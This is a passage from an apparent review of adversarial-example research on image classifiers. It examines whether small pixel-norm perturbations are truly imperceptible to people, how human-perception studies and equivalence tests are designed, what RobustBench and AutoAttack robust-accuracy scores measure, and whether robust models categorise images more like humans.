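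Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reanalysed those data and found that the upright perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. A separate group of 50 people, given unlimited time, still confused cats and dogs slightly more often (13.5% against 8.9%). Some of the effect may therefore come from noise hiding important details.

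Veerabadran and colleagues then used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels and let people look for as long as they liked. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph and were asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. In the most informative experiment, neither version showed a cat. One was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, such as "truck". People's choices changed with the question, so they could not simply have been picking the noisier picture.

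Across the three experiments, people chose the version the classifiers favoured about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. At two grey levels in the cat-or-truck experiment, people chose it on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing, while a classifier not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85%. The human effect is tiny but statistically reliable. People made few errors when naming single pictures, even at 16 levels.

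These experiments did not test whether people could see the changes. Both versions were on the screen, so some participants may have spotted a difference and used it. The results show that small, label-preserving changes can sway a forced choice, but not that people respond to changes they cannot see.

### Which constraint an argument needs

An attack can add visible noise and still show that a model has made a mistake, as long as the image's correct label stays the same. Invisibility is useful mainly as indirect evidence that the label is unchanged. It is good evidence for clear images but poor evidence for borderline ones.

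An attacker who has to get past a human inspector must keep the picture's true label, because otherwise the model's answer might be right. The inspector must also fail to notice the alteration under working conditions, usually without the original for comparison. An artist protecting a painting from image generators also needs the change to be inconspicuous, but the label hardly matters.

Training or certifying a model to give one answer throughout a budget relies on the strongest assumption, that every image within the budget keeps its label, including images that no attack has yet produced. The hand-drawn MNIST digits show that this assumption fails at 0.4, and the CIFAR-10 check suggests that it also fails for some pictures at 8/255.

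To claim that machines see differently from people, researchers need to measure how people respond to the same perturbations, rather than rely on the changes looking like harmless noise. When people's responses are measured, the difference is still large, at 52% against 85% for changes of two grey levels.

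## What evidence papers give for calling a change imperceptible

Researchers support the claim that a change is imperceptible with anything from a citation to an experiment on hundreds of people. The table ranks six common kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A citation of an earlier paper | The budget matches earlier work | Whether anyone tested its visibility, and on what images |
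| A few example figures | Some changes of this size are hard to see on the reader's screen | All the images not printed |
| A norm | No value changed by more than the limit | How visible the resulting pattern is |
| An image-quality score | One attack distorts images less than another, according to one formula | The score at which people begin to notice |
| A small user study | One attack is much easier to notice than another | Small effects and, without unaltered pictures, false alarms |
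| A controlled detection experiment | How often people detect these changes under stated conditions | Other attacks, images and conditions |

The one exception to this ranking is an L-infinity norm below half a grey level, which proves on its own that the change is invisible because rounding to whole grey levels removes it.

### How often papers give any evidence

Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them measured perturbations with pixel norms. Of those 27, 20% assumed, without giving evidence, that norms match human perception, 50% used norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason. The percentages must be rounded, since 20% of 27 is 5.4.

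They describe the 27 papers as recent and say each had over 100 citations, but they give no list or selection rule, either here or in the 2019 version. Without these, nobody can repeat the count or check how they classified each paper. Heavily cited papers are a good guide to what other researchers copy, but not to typical practice.

No later survey appears to have repeated the count. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) come closest in *Hide and Seek*. They write that very few attack papers had used human evaluators, and cite two that did. They then tested 20 attacks on six sets of images, with a default budget of 8/255 for attacks that needed one. From more than 1,500 questionnaire responses, they concluded that most of the attacks were not stealthy to human eyes. However, half of the 20 were backdoor attacks, which plant a trigger such as a small black-and-white square in the training images,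 so the overall conclusion is not specific to norm-limited noise.

*SCOOTER* reviews papers on unrestricted attacks, which change colours or content without a norm limit. It cites three papers that did not assess image quality, six that relied on automated scores and seven that used human raters, though these are examples and not a full count. According to the earlier *How Real Is Real?* (2024), which describes the project's prototype, none of the human studies offered statistically significant results.

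### Citations, figures and norms

A citation is good evidence that a change is imperceptible only if the earlier paper tested similar images, attacks and budgets. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* takes its budget of 4/255 from ACE, an earlier method, and states in the main text that noise of this size is "indeed imperceptible". The supplement reports a test with volunteers, but the results do not establish whether the volunteers could see the noise.

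One figure with a plainly visible change disproves the claim that every change within a budget is invisible. Figures with no visible change are weaker evidence for the claim, because the researchers may have chosen images that look clean.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) uses examples to challenge a claim about labels. The researchers examined attacks that had fooled one classifier within 8/255 and noticed that the changes "not infrequently" affected what people saw too. The note describes the assumption behind benchmarks inconsistently, first as people not seeing a different class and later as the changes being imperceptible.

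A norm can show that a budget is far too large. In *A critique of the DeepSec Platform*, Carlini (2019) objected that DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, used CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, three and six times the usual size, and went up to 0.6 in other tests. A budget of 0.6 allows the uniform grey images that Mądry and colleagues had warned about. It even lets an attacker replace the image with a faint copy of any other picture, limited to the grey levels from 102 to 153.

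Carlini called these budgets too large to be meaningful because, in his view, a norm limit exists to ensure that the true label cannot change. His argument doesn't depend on visibility, so it isn't evidence that changes within a smaller budget are invisible.

### Image-quality scores

Some papers present quality scores as direct measurements of invisibility. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) lists PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS under the heading "imperceptibility metrics". The paper's new attack has an average LPIPS distance of 0.0069 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.0085 for the L-infinity version of AutoAttack. The lower distance supports the claim that the new attack distorts pictures less as measured by LPIPS, but people might see both changes or neither.

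The revised version of a benchmark called RAID is more careful. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, built it to test detectors of AI-generated images. It contains 216,000 altered pictures, made from 24,000 originals with three attacks at three budgets. For each budget, they report the average distance from the originals, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

| Budget | LPIPS (0 = identical) | SSIM (1 = identical) |
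|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

Eddoubi and colleagues write that a low LPIPS distance supports a claim of lower measured distortion but not of human imperceptibility. They therefore do not call their perturbations imperceptible at any of the three budgets, though they still refer to imperceptible changes in general in their abstract and introduction.

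Random noise within the same limits reduced the detectors' ability to separate real from generated pictures by 10% to 16%, while the attack reduced it by 65% to 87%. The detectors are therefore especially vulnerable to the attack, whether or not people can see the change, so the finding doesn't depend on calling the change imperceptible.

An LPIPS value means little without its context. RAID's average LPIPS at 8/255 is about 12 times the 0.0076 that *Multiple Perturbation Attack* gives for projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, where the root-mean-square change was about seven levels. The pixel changes are similar in size, but the pictures themselves differ in size. Even within RAID, the standard deviation at 8/255 is nearly as large as the average, so some pictures must have much higher distances than others.

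Comparisons with human ratings give another reason to be cautious about automated measures. *SCOOTER* combined eight of them into one score and used it to rank six unrestricted attacks. Natural Color Fool, which recolours parts of a photograph, ranked best, but people rated its pictures as the most obviously altered. For individual pictures, even the most consistent of 15 quality measures rarely correlated above 0.3 with the human ratings.

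### Small user studies and substitutes for people

A small study can be enough to compare attacks. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants sat in one room and used the same 27-inch monitor. They each saw 100 pictures, each for two seconds, and scored the artefacts from 1 to 5. Of these pictures, 25 were originals and 25 came from each of three attacks. The paper concludes that one attack was less noticeable than the other two, and this design can support such a comparison. The scores cannot give a detection rate, because they combine how noticeable a flaw is with how much it harms the picture.

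*IAP* calls its new patches "highly imperceptible" based on a 4.2% detection rate. A few participants said both pictures in a pair were altered, which the paper attributes to suspicion that grew over repeated comparisons. The study could have measured that suspicion by including pairs of identical pictures, as Laidlaw and colleagues did.

Other researchers use models in place of people. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies large, plainly visible changes after which a model still labels the picture correctly. These examples matter only if people can no longer recognise the picture. Borji notes that earlier papers, including his own, had assumed people could not recognise it, without testing this.

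Borji released a protocol for the missing experiment but did not collect data from a large group. In the protocol, participants see one picture at a time and choose a class or "cannot tell", and nobody sees the same picture at two perturbation strengths. Some pictures carry random noise with the same L2 norm as the attack, and unaltered pictures serve as attention checks. His main evidence comes from a second classifier that played no part in making the changes, along with a pilot study of five people who gave 260 answers.

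The pilot supports his main assumption but casts doubt on the substitute. At an L2 norm of 16 on CIFAR-10, a root-mean-square change of about 74 levels, the attacked model was right every time, the second classifier was right 48.5% of the time, and people were right only 8% of the time. The human figure is based on 12 answers, but its 95% confidence interval reaches only 25%.

The classifier also recognised the attacked pictures much more often than pictures with equally strong noise (80% against 20% at a norm of 5). People scored 63% and 50%, but they gave too few answers to show a real difference. Borji acknowledges that his claim about the difference between attacked and noisy pictures still depends mainly on the classifier. The paper tests this assumption about people, but its opening cites earlier work for another, that imperceptible noise can fool a model.

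### Why finding no difference is not enough

Researchers often want to show that people cannot tell altered pictures from originals. Finding no significant difference in an ordinary significance test does not establish this, because the study may have been too small to detect one.

Suppose that people who see an altered picture beside its original can pick the altered one 60% of the time. In a study with 50 trials, they need at least 32 correct answers to rule out guessing at the usual 5% level, and they will get that many only about a third of the time. The other two thirds of such studies will find "no significant difference", although people can see something. Smaller studies are even more likely to reach that result, so researchers who treat it as evidence that a change is imperceptible benefit from collecting less data.

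In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin before collecting data, which is the smallest effect they would consider important. Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the true effect is at least that large. The researchers may claim equivalence only if the data rule this out.

The choice of margin determines what the claim means and how many trials the study needs. If people are guessing, a study needs about 610 independent trials for an 80% chance of success with a margin of 55% correct, but only about two dozen with a margin of 75%, the usual detection threshold. Success with the 75% margin would show only that the changes are below that threshold, and people might still pick the altered picture 65% of the time.

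Average ratings can differ in either direction, so researchers use two one-sided tests (TOST). Let Δ be the average rating of real pictures minus that of altered ones, and let m be the margin. One test must reject Δ ≤ −m and the other Δ ≥ m. At the 5% level, both tests reject when the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between −m and m.

### SCOOTER, a proposed standard

*SCOOTER* turns this procedure into a complete protocol for online studies, with free software and a set of rated images. Participants are recruited through Prolific and earn £9 an hour for a session of about 18 minutes. They must use a laptop or desktop computer, speak fluent English and report normal colour vision.

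Participants then go through three kinds of check:

- **Colour vision.** They look at five pictures of coloured dots, four with a hidden digit and one without. A single mistake excludes them.
- **Comprehension.** They read what counts as a modification, including noise, filters and odd colours. They must then find the edited picture in at least five of six pairs.
- **Attention.** The main task contains three badly corrupted pictures and three with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Failing two of these six excludes a participant.

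The researchers invited 128 people to the first experiment. Seventeen failed the colour test, 16 the comprehension check and 5 the attention checks, and 16 dropped out for other reasons, which left 74. Many of those who failed the colour test had missed the option for "no digit", so some were probably careless rather than colour-blind.

In the main task, each participant sees 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones, one at a time, along with the attention checks. They rate each picture on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2). A statistical model accounts for different people seeing different pictures, and TOST tests whether the average ratings for real and altered pictures differ by less than 0.2 points.

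The researchers based both the margin and the recommended sample of 50 people on their first three experiments. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each experiment and calculated how much the group averages varied. In the experiment with the widest spread, the group averages for real photographs ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, within 0.2 of the overall average of 0.92.

The margin therefore reflects how much ratings of real photographs vary between groups, not a visual threshold. An average can also hide a few failures. If 5% of an attack's pictures looked "definitely modified" to everyone and the rest looked as real as the originals, the average would fall by only about 0.15 points, and the attack could pass.

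The team tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators.

| Attack | Method | Participants | Real photographs | Altered pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 74 | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 61 | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 61 | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
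| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 50 | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 50 | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 50 | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test, and even the smallest difference was more than five times the margin. The paper treats these failures as evidence that people can tell the pictures apart. Strictly, this repeats the mistake it warns against, because a small study could also fail to prove equivalence. The conclusion is still right, since a direct test would easily detect differences this large.

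People also trusted real photographs less when the altered ones were harder to identify. Real photographs had an average rating of 0.59 in the AdvPP experiment and 0.72 in the ACA experiment, compared with 0.92 or more in the others. Ratings of altered pictures alone would not have shown this.

The results do not apply to 8/255, because none of the six attacks had a pixel-norm limit. The team also attacked a classifier trained to resist changes of up to 4/255, so the attacks may have made larger changes than they would need against an ordinary model. Researchers could use the same protocol for norm-limited noise, but they would need to control how large the pictures appear. *SCOOTER* asks participants to set their screens to full brightness, but screen resolution still varies. A pass would show that the altered pictures arouse no extra suspicion, but the changes could still be visible, because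 participants never compare an altered picture directly with its original.

A full study costs about £215 per attack. The team also tried GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which could rate nearly 3,000 pictures for about $5. Its ratings, like people's, classed most pictures from four of the attacks as altered, but they averaged +0.50 for AdvPP's pictures, compared with −0.52 from people.

### Judging a typical claim

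An invented but typical sentence from an attack paper reads, "We set the budget to 8/255, thus the perturbations are imperceptible." The paper attacks 224-pixel photographs, cites two earlier papers, prints four examples and reports a low average LPIPS distance.

As a claim about every change within the budget, the sentence is false. Coarse stripes of eight levels are easy to see on a plain background, and most participants in the survey by Redgrave and Czajka could identify bird pictures altered at 8/255. The perturbations from this particular attack might still be invisible in these photographs. To support that narrower claim, the researchers would have to show the following:

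- People cannot tell the altered picture from its original when they see both. If the claim is only that a picture shown alone arouses no suspicion, the paper should say so.
- The test used the files that fooled the model, after rounding and any resizing, and a random sample of them instead of hand-picked examples.
- The picture size, viewing distance, screen and exposure time were at least as favourable for detection as the conditions the claim is meant to cover.
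- The participants could detect a stronger version of the same perturbation, which rules out inattention. In a yes/no task, unaltered pictures must also provide a false alarm rate.
- The result fell within a margin chosen in advance, both overall and for the pictures with the most smooth area, where noise is easiest to see.

Suppose researchers show 20 people 40 pairs of pictures each and accept the claim that a change is imperceptible only if the whole 90% confidence interval is below 55% correct. If people are right on 412 of the 800 trials, or 51.5%, the interval runs from 48.6% to 54.4%, and the claim passes. If they are right on 424, or 53%, the difference from guessing is still not significant in an ordinary test (p = 0.09), but the interval runs from 50.1% to 55.9%, so the claim fails. Both intervals treat the 800 answers as independent. Allowing for differences between people and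 between pictures would probably widen them, and even the first result might then fail.

Without such an experiment, the researchers could still write that no colour value changes by more than eight grey levels, because the norm bound proves it.

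## What a robust accuracy score measures

Many papers on defences compare models by their robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public leaderboard with a fixed attack and fixed budgets. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built it because researchers had published thousands of papers on adversarial examples, and many defences that looked strong had only made the usual attacks fail (*RobustBench*, 2021).

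### How RobustBench scores a model

RobustBench uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, the L-infinity budget is 4/255. The attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights.

The standard attack, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn:

1. Projected gradient descent, with step sizes that adjust themselves, tries to raise the usual loss.
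2. The same method tries to raise a different loss, based on the gap between the model's output for the correct class and its output for the strongest rival. Multiplying all the outputs by a constant does not affect this loss, so a model gains nothing by being extremely confident, which can shrink the usual gradient almost to zero.
3. An attack called FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
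4. Square Attack tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. It needs no gradient.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones. An image counts as lost if any of the four attacks succeeds or if the model misclassifies the unaltered image. A score of 75.28% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images means that 7,528 survived.

A successful attack proves that the budget contains a change that fools the model. An attack can also miss such a change that a better attack might find, so the score is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

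To keep that bound close to the truth, RobustBench excludes three kinds of model that tend to defeat standard attacks without being much more robust: models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image.

### The leading scores in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. The same technique held first place in all four tables.

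| Images | Budget | Models | Average score | Top score | Top model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 87.28% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 44.78% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 62.12% | 78.8% |

*MeanSparse* (2024) introduced a technique that modifies a trained model so that it suppresses small variations in its internal features. On CIFAR-10, this raised the robust accuracy of the previous leader, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, from 73.71% to 75.28%. A test on 10,000 images has a sampling error of about 0.8 percentage points either way, but comparisons between models are more precise because every model is tested on the same images.

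Every entry in the snapshot dates from 2024 or earlier, so current models can probably score higher than the leaderboard shows. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reported 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, nearly nine points above the top entry. They trained a model with a billion parameters on about a billion images from the web.

On CIFAR-10, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its model is randomised, so RobustBench's rules exclude it. The test used a version of AutoAttack that averages over the model's random behaviour, but Croce and colleagues warn that this averaging can miss successful attacks.

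Even scores labelled "AutoAttack" are not always comparable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits the FAB attack and uses only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. It reports that its results are about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's figures for the same models.

### From a high score to invisible changes

A reader might conclude from a high score that a model resists changes people cannot see. Four assumptions could support conclusions of this kind:

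- The budget contains every invisible change.
- The budget contains only invisible changes.
- The attacks succeed whenever the budget contains a change that fools the model.
- The original label is right for every image within the budget.

R(S) is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly no matter which change an attacker picks from a set S. Adding changes to S can lower R(S) but never raise it. The set of invisible changes is I, the set of changes within the budget is B, and the published score is s.

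If the budget B contains every invisible change, the model's robust accuracy against invisible changes, R(I), is at least its robust accuracy against the whole budget, R(B). If the attacks also find a change that fools the model whenever B contains one, R(B) equals the measured score s. Under both assumptions, R(I) ≥ s, even if B also contains visible changes. But if B does contain visible changes, a low score doesn't show that the model is weak against invisible ones, because the visible changes may have caused the errors.

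However, the budget excludes some invisible changes. People miss many small shifts and rotations whose norms are far above 8/255, and the typical participant in Sen and colleagues' study missed a box on the cat at more than twice that strength. RobustBench's norm tables do not cover such changes, so a model with a high score could still fail on them.

The budget also includes changes that people can see. In Redgrave and Czajka's survey, people identified most of the bird pictures altered at 8/255, and even most of those altered at 4/255, the ImageNet budget.

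The assumption about the attacks is better supported, at least for ordinary models. Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported for almost every model they tested. More elaborate attacks on some leading models lowered their scores only slightly further.

They also describe an exception, a model that satisfied all their rules but lost more than 10 further points of accuracy when Square Attack ran after the three gradient-based attacks. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who can use gradients should normally do better than one who can't. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, the model's score fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

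Croce and colleagues say they rely on budgets chosen so that the true label should stay the same. They do not list invisibility as a criterion, though they do call norm-limited changes imperceptible when contrasting them with fog, blur and other common corruptions. The labelling test by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that the original label no longer fits up to about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images.

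### The case for norm budgets

A high score therefore doesn't show that a model is robust to invisible changes, but the benchmark's defenders don't need to claim that it does. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-limited changes "a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness". Mądry and colleagues likewise treated the L-infinity ball as a starting point.

Suppose a real attacker can make every change in B and others besides, and call this larger set F. Then R(F) ≤ R(B) ≤ s, so a model that scores 40% on the benchmark will classify at most 40% of the images correctly against this attacker. A high score is therefore necessary but not sufficient for high accuracy against the attacker. This holds regardless of what people can see, provided the original labels are right. It also holds if AutoAttack misses some successful changes, because those could only lower the true figure.

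Tests by Redgrave and Czajka give direct evidence that the benchmark exposes a real weakness, since ordinary networks failed on changes that are close to invisible. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 93.6% on unaltered images to 37.5% under attack at 1/255. On bird pictures, another ordinary network fell from 76.9% to 0.05% at the same budget, and people almost always missed changes of that size in those pictures.

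A norm budget also has the practical advantage that any two laboratories can check whether an image is within it and get the same answer, which they could not do with "looks the same to a person". It permits proofs as well. A certified defence comes with a proven lower bound on R(B), and an attack gives an upper bound, so the true value must lie between them. RobustBench reports only the upper bound because, according to Croce and colleagues, certified bounds are often far too low.

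*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, gives reasons to study adversarial examples besides stopping an attacker, including learning how a system behaves in the worst case and measuring progress towards human abilities. A worst-case test needs an agreed set of allowed changes, but the changes need not be invisible.

The guide also recommends that researchers state exactly what the attacker knows and can do, and design attacks for each defence. RobustBench follows this advice only in part so that it can use a standard test. It partly compensates by flagging doubtful results and inviting other researchers to submit stronger attacks.

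### Which attackers need to go unnoticed

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues examined the security threats that defence papers used as motivation and argued that few of these threats require an altered image to be indistinguishable from a particular original.

A spammer can send any message that still sells the product, and nobody compares it with an earlier version. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. Both have far more freedom than a norm budget allows, so a defence against small changes may not hinder them at all.

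Attackers who aren't limited to small changes can usually still make them, so a model that fails the benchmark is also unsafe against these attackers. Against them, the score is useful only for ruling models out. If a spammer has an easier method than making small changes, raising a model's score from 60% to 75% may not stop any messages.

Some people may need small changes, such as artists protecting their work and attackers who must get past a human inspector. But an inspector who doesn't have the original can be fooled by any picture that doesn't look suspicious. The right limit would depend on the inspector's screen, viewing time and false alarm rate, and there is no reason to expect it to be 8/255.

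The criticism is therefore strong against papers that present a benchmark score as evidence of security, but much weaker against those that use the score to study why models make mistakes that people do not.

### How one budget can reverse a ranking

A model's score at 8/255 does not determine its score at 1/255. Redgrave and Czajka trained the same network on bird pictures in several ways and tested each version at four budgets. Every method that used attacks in training allowed changes of up to 8/255. The table gives the share of pictures classified correctly.

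| Training method | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks in training | 76.9% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Standard adversarial training | 37.4% | 30.8% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Redgrave and Czajka's method | 63.3% | 50.1% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 60.7% | 51.4% | 42.5% | 26.7% | 7.8% |

Redgrave and Czajka's method prevents the training attack from altering the parts of the picture that matter most for its class, which a program chose in this version. Standard adversarial training scores more than three times as high as their method at 8/255, but 19 points lower at 1/255. A benchmark that reported only 8/255 would therefore rank the two in the wrong order for anyone concerned with changes people cannot see.

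Part of the explanation is that an attacker can always choose to change nothing, so accuracy at 1/255 can never exceed accuracy on unaltered pictures. Standard training lowered that limit to 37.4%.

But high scores at both budgets are possible, since friendly adversarial training, which uses attacks that only just fool the model, did best at both. These results also don't isolate the effect of the training budget, because every method used the same one. When Addepalli and colleagues doubled it from 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell. Training at 8/255 rather than 1/255 probably has a similar effect, but testing this directly would require training the same network in the same way at both budgets.

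Bunzel measured how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images. The leaderboard models that could be matched with ordinary models of the same design were on average 7.9 points less accurate than those models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet at 4/255. Most systems process unaltered images most of the time, so a user who looks only at the robust score could choose a worse model.

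The leaderboard's single budget also makes it a poor test of models without adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares many image classifiers and finds that AutoAttack reduces nearly all such models to below 10% accuracy, so it uses weaker attacks for its main comparison. Publishing accuracy at several budgets, as Redgrave and Czajka do, would avoid much of this problem.

### How mislabelled images lower the ceiling

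A fixed budget can also make a good model look worse than it is, because the benchmark keeps the original label even when an attack has changed how people would label the image.

Bartoldson and colleagues came across this problem while estimating how far larger models and more data could raise the CIFAR-10 score. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial training data, and fitted the loss with a formula. For perfectly realistic training images, it is

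L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of model parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. When they converted the remaining loss to accuracy, it came to about 90%, close to their estimate for people.

They then removed the 727 images their labellers had judged invalid. Their model's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, because its 7,371 correct answers were now out of 9,273 images instead of 10,000. The estimate for people rose from 90.46% to 96.46%. Nearly six points of the model's apparent shortfall may therefore come from invalid images in the test rather than from the model.

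These corrected scores are only rough, because the labellers examined only the images that the model got wrong. Some images it got right may also have no longer fit their labels, and the correction does not remove those. An attack on a different model would produce different images, so a fair benchmark would need fresh human labels for each model tested. The match between the two 90% figures is also less impressive than it looks, because the formula extrapolates far beyond the models trained for the study, and the labellers appear to have disagreed with some labels even before the attack.

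CIFAR-10 is not nearly solved, even allowing for both problems, because the corrected score is still 17 points below the estimated human score. According to the formula, closing that gap with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful chips available in 2024.

### Tests outside the norm budget

The exact budget would matter less if robustness at 4/255 carried over to other kinds of change, and Wang and colleagues found that it partly does. They trained their ImageNet models only against L-infinity attacks, then tested them with an L2 budget of 2 and an L1 budget of 75. Their best model beat the previous records for models trained this way by about 14 and 13 points. The new attacks still used norm limits, so this is weak evidence about robustness to shifts, recolouring or changes of shape.

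In 2019, Kang, Sun and colleagues introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that a model was not trained against. Some of these attacks add artificial fog or snow and adjust the pattern to fool the model. The researchers found that existing defences gave little protection against these unforeseen attacks, and that L-infinity scores gave a narrow picture of robustness. The much larger models trained since then might do better.

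RobustBench has separate leaderboards for common corruptions such as blur and bad weather. The score is a model's average accuracy over many types and severities of corruption, none chosen by an attacker. It indicates how well the model classifies ordinary degraded images, but not how well it would classify images an attacker had altered to make it fail.

### Whether higher scores bring models closer to people

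One reason to care about robust accuracy is the hope that models with high scores perceive images more as people do. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) found some support for this in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They took 18 networks with different robust accuracies and examined the images that each one would confidently assign to a class, such as "cat". To collect these images, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the network's confidence in the class exceeded 90%.

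They then measured in how many independent directions these images varied. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the main directions, one measure of the effective number of directions is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The set of images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned to one class had a dimension of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. The set of real photographs of one class had a dimension of about 10. The network therefore classifies a vast range of images as cats, most of which look like noise to people.

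Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower numbers, so the score tracks something relevant. But even the most robust networks were far from the figure for photographs. That figure is also limited to the photographs in a dataset, while a person might also call drawings and very noisy pictures cats.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, directly tested whether robust models agree with people. They used four ImageNet models trained to resist changes of 4/255, with robust accuracies from 42% to 62%. For each pair of models, they searched the output of an image generator for pictures that the two models confidently classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. This gave 1,008 pictures covering eight classes.

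Sixty people each judged 168 of the pictures. They chose between the two models' answers, with no time limit, and said how sure they were. Ten people saw each picture.

| Predictor of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four models, on pictures designed to divide it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Each of the four models, on pictures designed to divide two others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
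| 17 other robust models, on all the pictures | 60.7% to 73.2% |
| The majority of the other people who saw the picture | about 85% to 87% |

The top row is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because two models disagree on each picture. Every human answer therefore agrees with exactly one of them, and the four results must average 50%. A single model could still have scored much higher than the rest. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a model that judged the pictures as people do would have scored about 86% to 88%. None of the four came close, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

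The 17 other models provide better evidence because nobody designed the pictures to fool them. All of them agreed with people more often than chance would predict, but on average they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% between two people.

These results are consistent with the models' robust accuracy, because the pictures were not small alterations of photographs and training within a norm budget does not directly teach a model how to handle images outside it. The results also do not show that adversarial training is useless for this purpose. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on simpler images in which people's judgments tended to match the robust model's output when it differed from an ordinary model's.

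Among the robust models, however, those with higher scores did not agree noticeably better with people. Of the original four, ResNet-101 had the lowest robust accuracy and Swin-L the highest, yet ResNet-101 agreed with people significantly more often on pictures designed to make other models disagree. Across the 17 other models, Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between agreement with people and accuracy under a 100-step attack.

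A sample of 17 models can easily miss a moderate correlation, since a rank correlation must reach about 0.48 to be significant even without correcting for multiple tests. All 17 came from the top 24 on the leaderboard, which leaves out weaker models that might have revealed a trend. Salvatore and colleagues may have found a link partly because their networks covered a wider range of robust accuracy.
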